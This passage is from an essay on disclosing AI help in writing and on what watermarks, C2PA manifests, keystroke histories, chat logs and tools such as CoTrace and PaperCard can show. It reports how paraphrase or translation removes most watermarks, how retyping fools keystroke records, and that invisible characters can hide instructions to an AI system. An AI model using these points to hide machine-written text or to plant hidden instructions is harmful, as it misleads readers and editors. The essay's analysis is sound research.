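Readers of an argument about a library may care more about who thought of the argument than about who phrased it. Paul Gigot took roughly this view when he defended Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the Authors Guild moved toward it when it withdrew its permission for outlining. A disclosure about ideas would also be fair to second-language writers such as the nurse, who would have nothing to report. A writer who put a model's arguments into beautiful prose would have to disclose where the arguments came from.

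Hardly anyone can verify a claim about where an idea came from. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test even for AI-generated text, which at least has wording to examine. IdeaLens can't determine the source of a particular argument either.

The Guild, which issues its own mark on the author's word, has answered a similar complaint by comparing the mark to a book contract. Authors who sign a book contract promise their publisher that the work is original. The publisher doesn't check, but no one dismisses the contract as a mere honour system, because an author who breaks the promise is liable. A promise about ideas could work the same way.

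This reply is partly right, but liability deters people from lying only if someone might discover the lie. A reader who knows the original may recognise a plagiarised novel. But if an author takes her argument from a chatbot and puts it in her own words, the evidence may be a single conversation that only she can open.

Honest writers may not know the answer either. A year later, the teacher could easily remember the model's suggestion for her central argument as her own. Writers have always picked up ideas from friends, books and overheard conversations without recording where they came from, and a newspaper columnist doesn't normally report that her sister suggested the second point. Anyone proposing a disclosure rule would have to explain why it should cover the model's suggestion but not the sister's. One possible reason is scale, because a model can supply every point in the essay in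 half a minute. That would justify a rule about essays whose main arguments came from a model, but not one about every suggestion.

### Reporting who is accountable

A disclosure could name someone who has checked the text and takes responsibility for it, without saying how the text was written. The European exemption works this way. The Commission asks for public contact details to ensure "public accountability and trust", so a reader who doubts the figure for the children knows where to write.

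Such a statement is much easier to verify than one about ideas, because a reader can check whether the named person exists and answers. It also doesn't burden the nurse for needing help with her English, and it encourages checking. Given how many false claims Russell and colleagues found in AI-generated articles, a reader probably gains more from a competent fact-check than from an icon.

The objection is that when a person takes responsibility for a text, readers can be left unaware that a model wrote it. Under the European exemption, a publisher could fill a newspaper with opinion pieces written by a model, have knowledgeable editors check them, and print them without a label. Someone would be responsible for each piece, but a councillor who used the number of pieces to judge how much the town cared about an issue would still be badly misled.

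The Commission's demanding standard for review concerns accuracy, so it doesn't help with this. Even with a promise to correct mistakes, *Forbes*'s readers would not have known that Monsanto had supplied Miller's draft. Naming an accountable person works well when readers want reliable information. But if they are judging a writer's skill, or taking a letter as evidence of what its writer cares about, they need to know something about how the text was written.

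### Reporting who did what

A disclosure could instead list the contributions. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes such a scheme on a small website for readers. Since November 2026, authors who list a book there must say whether they used AI tools. If they did, they tick at least one of seven items, including writing, editing or proofreading, brainstorming or outlining, and translation. Readers see an "AI disclosed" badge, the ticked items, and a warning that nobody has verified them.

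MyBibliotheca argues that disclosure gives readers information they may want before choosing a book, and is not a penalty or a judgment on the book's quality. A checklist serves that aim better than a single label, because the nurse would tick "editing or proofreading" and readers could see how small the model's part was.

The list works less well for the librarian. He and the shopkeeper would both tick "writing or story content", and because the list covers only what the AI did, it wouldn't show that one of them had supplied fourteen points and the other a single line. To tell these two apart, readers also need to know what the person did. They could learn this from contribution statements like those in scientific journals, if the statements also had a place for a model's contribution.

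The usual objection to a fuller list is that it takes too much work. The teacher would have to consider all nine contributions for each of the thirty turns. Hardly anyone would do this for a letter to a local newspaper, and few people would read the result. A long form might also put off conscientious writers most, since careless ones would tick a box at random.

That is a serious objection to a complete account but not to a short one. The librarian could write: "The arguments and evidence are mine. A language model wrote the text, and I checked the figures." This takes him less than a minute and covers wording, ideas and checking. The shopkeeper could write: "A language model wrote this essay from one line of mine, and I haven't checked its claims." He would be reluctant to print that, which might make him pick up the phone and check.

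The teacher would find her sentence harder to write because she no longer knows which parts are hers. She could still truthfully say that she and a model rewrote the essay together and that the main argument began with the model. A short list doesn't require her to assign every phrase. But its claims about ideas are no easier to verify, so MyBibliotheca's warning that authors report for themselves is sensible.

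### If everyone uses AI

One could argue that the need to disclose AI use is temporary. Once nearly every writer uses a model, a label saying so will be about as informative as a note that the writer used a computer. If 99 writers in 100 use AI, the statement "I used AI" has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, because a reader could have guessed it.

This is right about the general label, but as that label becomes less informative, the rarer statement that no AI was used becomes more informative. In the same example, a truthful "I used no AI" would carry 6.6 bits. That favours marks like the Guild's, which identify texts written without AI. Publishers disagree about how practical such marks are. Entangled Text reports that Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark, while Austrian publishers think a general AI-free sticker is unworkable and have instead adopted a model contract with a disclosure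 clause.

More importantly, even if everyone used a model, they wouldn't all use it in the same way. Some of the 99 writers would still be like the nurse and others like the shopkeeper. Disclosure would still be useful, just as ingredient lists are useful even though nearly all packaged food contains several ingredients.

Some items could drop off the list. If readers came to assume that a model phrases most opinion pieces, writers would have little reason to mention it, just as they don't mention a spell-checker now. But readers still wouldn't know whether anybody had checked the visitor numbers, or whether the girl by the radiator exists.

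## What records of the writing process can show

The librarian disclosed that the arguments are his and that a model wrote the text. A provenance record could help a reader check this instead of taking his word for it. The essay might carry a hidden mark from the model or a signed file about its origin. The librarian might also have kept his edit history, his chat log or a structured statement of who did what. These records cover different parts of the work, so good evidence about who wrote the words may be useless for finding out who came up with the ideas.

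### Watermarks in the wording

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's choice of words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes a common design. Before the model draws each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then adds a little to the score of every green one.

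In the toy example of "The dog chased", the scores were 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". If only "ball" is green and the software adds 1 to its score, the probability of "ball" rises from 0.24 to 0.47. Readers will not notice anything odd about a dog chasing a ball.

Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting at each position and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in an unmarked text should be green. For a text with *g* green tokens out of *n*, the surplus in standard deviations is

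$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, *z* is 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have that many by chance.

Schäfer and colleagues tested eleven watermarking methods on passages of 200 tokens. They set each detector to flag about 1 percent of the same model's unmarked English passages. Then they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase or translate the marked passages. The table shows the share that each of three detectors still caught.

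| Method | Unchanged | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, from Google DeepMind | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, the team's own, at its stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

SynthID's results after translation are close to what false alarms alone might produce. DEW does better because it gives similar marks to words with similar meanings, so part of the pattern can survive a change of language. But GPT-4o-mini rated the prose somewhat worse at DEW's stronger setting. Rewriting may also change how often a detector flags unmarked text, so the 1 percent rate of false alarms holds only for the original English.

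These tests are harsher than most human editing because a model replaced the wording throughout. *MarkTune* (2025) also tests watermarks by deleting words and substituting synonyms, but treats paraphrasing as more realistic because changing single tokens damages the prose.

Detection works better on longer texts. A 1,000-word essay has about 1,300 tokens, and its *z* is about 2.5 times that of a 200-token passage with the same proportion of surplus green tokens. If half the tokens in the teacher's *alternating draft* still come from the model with their pattern intact, and 65 percent of those are green, *z* is about 5.4. That is strong evidence that a model wrote part of the essay, but it doesn't show which part. If the nurse accepted 62 single-token corrections from the same model, *z* would be only about 0.5, and a detector would find nothing.

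A strong watermark shows that a particular company's model probably produced some of the wording, but outsiders can work out the pattern of some watermarks and imitate it. A missing watermark proves even less, because many models don't add one and people who run a model on their own computer can usually turn watermarking off.

Even a perfect watermark would not show where the ideas came from, because the software computes it from the tokens and the key. The essays produced from the librarian's fourteen points and the shopkeeper's single line would carry the same kind of mark. A model can also add a watermark to an essay that a person has already finished, by rephrasing it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) finds that this works well for books and Wikipedia articles, which a model can rephrase freely, but less well for computer code. The reviewer imagined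 by Sharma and colleagues has a model write up the flaws she found in a paper, so her review would carry a watermark even though she found every flaw herself.

A watermark also doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. If a newspaper editor phoned the library and confirmed the shopkeeper's figure for the children, the watermark would not change.

### Signed metadata and plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed information to a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls each statement about a file's origin, such as that a certain program generated it, an "assertion". Software combines the assertions into a claim and signs it on behalf of a person or organisation. The assertions and the signed claim together form a "manifest".

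A valid signature shows who vouches for the assertions and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. If the shopkeeper retyped his essay in a program that recorded all typing as human writing, the manifest could have a valid signature but a false account of where the words came from.

Plain text, unlike an image file, has no separate place for a manifest, so C2PA encodes the manifest in variation selectors. These are invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a black-and-white symbol and a colour emoji. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can convert any manifest into a string of them. According to a developer's page, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the string survives copying and pasting.

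The people who maintain Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, object to this. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that Unicode's rules don't allow, since a selector should follow a character it can modify. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (March 2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software display misplaced selectors the way it displays missing characters, usually as small boxes. One of their worries was that invisible text can hide instructions to an AI system. Under their proposal, a manifest of 5,000 bytes could appear as thousands of boxes at the end of a short essay.

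The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* later announced revised rules for these characters. Minutes of the consortium's technical committee recommend a formal liaison with C2PA, so the two sides may still agree on a method. C2PA also lets publishers put the manifest in a visible block of code or in a web page's HTML, but a reader who copies a paragraph would not normally copy either one. None of these methods gives the reader of a printed newspaper anything to check.

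### Keystrokes and pastes

Programs such as Grammarly Authorship record a text as someone writes it and distinguish what the writer typed from what she pasted or generated with AI. For the nurse's *corrected draft*, this history would show 1,000 words appearing over a weekend, followed by 62 corrections, four of which she undid. The history could help her if a detector wrongly flagged her essay. It would also help the councillor who wants to know how much residents mind the closure, because it is the only one of these records that shows how long they spent typing.

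One weakness of the history is that a person can retype a model's text. At 40 words a minute, the shopkeeper would need 25 minutes to type out his chosen essay, and the program would count every word as typed. A close look might show that he rarely paused or rewrote a sentence, but he could fake some pauses and revisions. Still, retyping would take longer than the 20 minutes he spent on the essay, so the record might deter people who use a model mainly to save time.

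A paste is also ambiguous. If the nurse had drafted her essay in another program and pasted it in, the history would show 1,000 words added at once, as it would for the shopkeeper.

An edit history can miss the most important contribution even if nobody tries to deceive. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical students. One types every word of an essay after the model has proposed its central thesis, and the other sets every goal and constraint and uses the model as a typist. A program that counts typed words would give the first student too much credit and the second too little. It would also miss the hour the librarian spent walking around the park and working out his reply about phones, because he typed nothing during that time.

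### Prompts and chat logs

A full chat log shows what the person asked for, what the model answered and in what order. For the *supplied points*, it would contain the fourteen notes, so a reader could compare them with the essay and see that "despite" came from the model. Chinese courts expect this kind of evidence from people who claim copyright in AI images. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are also documenting their engineers' contributions, because they can't be sure of copyright in code that AI writes.

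But a log may be incomplete. The librarian could have asked a different model for fourteen arguments the day before and typed them into a new chat as his own. A saved copy is easy to edit, and the company that holds the original may delete the original. The log also doesn't show what he got from a friend or a book before the chat began.

Long logs are hard to use even when they are complete. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess how two students had used a language model for an assignment. The graduate students said reading the raw logs took a long time or led them to focus on the beginning.

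### Tracing each requirement to its source

Kim and colleagues developed a program called CoTrace to do this reading. It divides the goal of a conversation into requirements, each of which someone could check separately, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a plan for a day in New York. Then it works as follows:

1. A language model splits every message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
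2. It records which action created, revised or deleted each requirement.
3. It judges whether earlier actions influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and gives each link a score.
4. The program adds up the scores separately for the person and the model.

The third step is the most useful for the teacher. The model wrote half a sentence that she made the central argument of her essay. CoTrace might therefore attribute the requirement "argue that the council will end up paying for study space elsewhere" to her, with indirect influence from the model. In a sample of 30 requirements that users had created, Kim and colleagues found that the model's influence most often came from users seeing something it had produced and then asking for a change or an addition.

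The team applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models did only 11 to 26 percent of the work of shaping goals, but at least 96 percent of the work of carrying them out. They contributed more to specific requirements than to the overall aim. In simulated collaborations, the model's share of new requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The shopkeeper's one-line prompt would leave the model at least as much to decide as those directions did.

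People don't always notice these decisions while they work. In a study of ten people who had planned trips with a model, nine said that CoTrace helped them see something about the collaboration they had missed. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have influenced them. The study is also weak evidence about essay writing, because it was small and involved only trip planning.

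CoTrace was more than 90 percent accurate in manual checks of a sample of dialogues. But a judgment that one remark influenced another is still an estimate. A log can show that the model mentioned study space before the teacher did, but not whether she would have thought of it herself.

Better evidence doesn't settle what someone deserves, either. The two assessors found broadly similar patterns of AI use in the logs, with and without CoTrace. One then gave a student 0, while the other kept the original mark of 100. They needed a rule about which uses of AI the assignment allowed, which they could not have got from any log.

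### Agents working between people

Chat logs are easiest to interpret when one person talks to one model. They are harder to interpret if, for example, the nurse and the librarian write a joint letter using agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own. Each uses an agent to turn rough notes into a proposal. The nurse's notes are about children, and the librarian's are about people looking for work. A third agent merges the proposals into a letter about loneliness, which the nurse and the librarian both approve. Neither chose that theme, and each may assume it came from the other.

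Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, call this "contribution dissolution". They argue that people who work together normally see each other make judgments, and can object and ask for reasons. A log records how a text was written, but it can't replace this experience or show whether the nurse could defend the letter's theme.

Their paper is a proposal for a workshop in October 2026. It includes an exercise in which participants receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with the agents. From these they have to work out

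- who first thought of the report's main theme;
- which of two collaborators prevailed in a disagreement;
- what the agents kept and what they lost when they rewrote people's contributions;
- who has to answer for the report if its main claim is false.

Imteyaz and colleagues predict that the log will give no definitive answers. They report no results, and their prediction seems too pessimistic for some of the questions. If the log includes the original notes, participants can often see which points survived. They can also see whether a framing first appeared in a person's notes or in an agent's output, though not who thought of it. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often forgot whether they or an AI had produced something. That is a reason to keep a log rather than rely on memory.

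The nurse and the librarian can settle the question of accountability by agreeing, before the letter goes out, who will deal with complaints. This question is different because it isn't about what happened. Someone who wants to know whether the nurse can defend the letter could ask her.

### Structured statements such as PaperCard

A statement can cover things that software doesn't observe. *PaperCard for Reporting Machine Assistance in Academic Writing* (Cho, Cho and Cho, 2023) proposes a form with four parts: whether the authors used AI, what kind of help it gave, a declaration about risks and accountability, and details of the model and prompts. The form lists nine kinds of help, from supplying the key ideas to proofreading and giving advice. The librarian would choose "drafting", which covers text that AI writes from an author's own content, and the shopkeeper would have to choose "key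 ideas" or "original content".

Cho and colleagues filled in a card for their own paper. They had given ChatGPT detailed outlines, used it to generate some of the content of several sections, and then edited the results heavily. They named the version, gave the dates and included their prompts.

Cho and colleagues also ran the prompts again on a later version of the model and suggest that consistent results can be evidence of a substantial human contribution. This is doubtful. The shopkeeper's ten essays may all have made the same three arguments because a model usually produces those arguments on the subject. They partly concede this, noting that a request for a simple list might give the same answer every time even if the person contributed little.

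A dishonest author can lie on a PaperCard. An honest one may not have kept track of every use, and may fear that reviewers will mark the paper down. Even a sincere statement can be too general. Imteyaz and colleagues state that they planned their proposal without AI and used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure". But the proposal also warns that an agent's tidying can restructure an argument and change who gets credit for it. Readers can't tell from the statement whether this happened to the proposal itself.

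For accountability, a signed statement is better evidence than any log. When the teacher writes "I will correct any mistakes", she is making a commitment, not reporting a past event that someone has to verify, and her signature is the evidence that she made it.

### A record for the alternating draft

The teacher could combine several of these records. Suppose she wrote the odd-numbered turns and the model the even-numbered ones, and that she saved every version. Her record might look like this:

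| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions | All thirty turns; 430 of the final 1,000 words first appeared in hers | copyright |
| Chat log | Her instructions and the model's replies, with the model's name and version | copyright and credit |
| History of the main argument | Model wrote half a sentence in turn 8; teacher expanded it in turn 9; model rewrote it in turn 10; teacher cut it by half in turn 11 | credit and origin of ideas |
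| Checks | Teacher read the essay twice; nobody checked the facts | accountability |
| Signed statement | Teacher approves the essay and will correct mistakes; name and email address | accountability |
| No field | Had she already thought of the main argument before turn 8? | origin of ideas, unanswered |

In a lawsuit over the paragraph with the central argument, a judge could compare turns 8 to 11 to find which phrases came from the human writer. The total of 430 words wouldn't decide the case, because the judge would still have to consider whether those words were creative and whether the defendant had used them.

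The history of the argument gives a reader good reason to credit the teacher with developing it. It also shows where the argument first appeared in the conversation, but she may have had the same thought earlier, perhaps on the bus that morning, and recognised it when the model wrote it. She could say so in her statement, but nobody could check whether it was true.

Her entry under "checks" is unflattering, and a writer who only wanted to look good would leave it out. It is probably the most important entry for an editor, who can still phone the council before printing the essay.

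### Privacy and cost

A full record can reveal far more than a reader needs. The librarian's log contains the story of a neighbour who was out of work, perhaps with details he left out of the essay. The nurse's keystroke history shows every mistake in her English, every sentence she removed or changed, and the hours she was awake. Kim and colleagues recommend using CoTrace on logs that people have agreed to share. But a student can hardly refuse to share hers if her teacher treats refusal as an admission of guilt.

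Writers can avoid most of this by publishing a short statement and keeping the full record to themselves unless a serious dispute arises. The teacher could also publish a hash of her log when the essay appears, so that she can show later that she hasn't changed it. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Nobody could read her conversation from the hash, but a judge could use it to check that the log she produced in court was the one she had when the essay appeared. The judge would still have to trust that the log was complete.

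Watermarking takes no effort from the writer. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues, SynthID made generating a passage about 12 percent slower, and checking one took a fiftieth of a second. Saving a chat log is also easy, but reading it takes time, and an editor who gets forty letters a day can't read thirty turns of chat for each. For an opinion piece, an editor could reasonably ask for two or three sentences on how it was written and the name of someone who will take responsibility for the facts. A full log makes more sense for a scientific paper, a disputed exam or a lawsuit.

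Editors and teachers should also be careful about what they infer from a missing record. A writer who does her first draft in a notebook has no keystroke history for it, and one who deletes old chats may only be protecting a neighbour's privacy.
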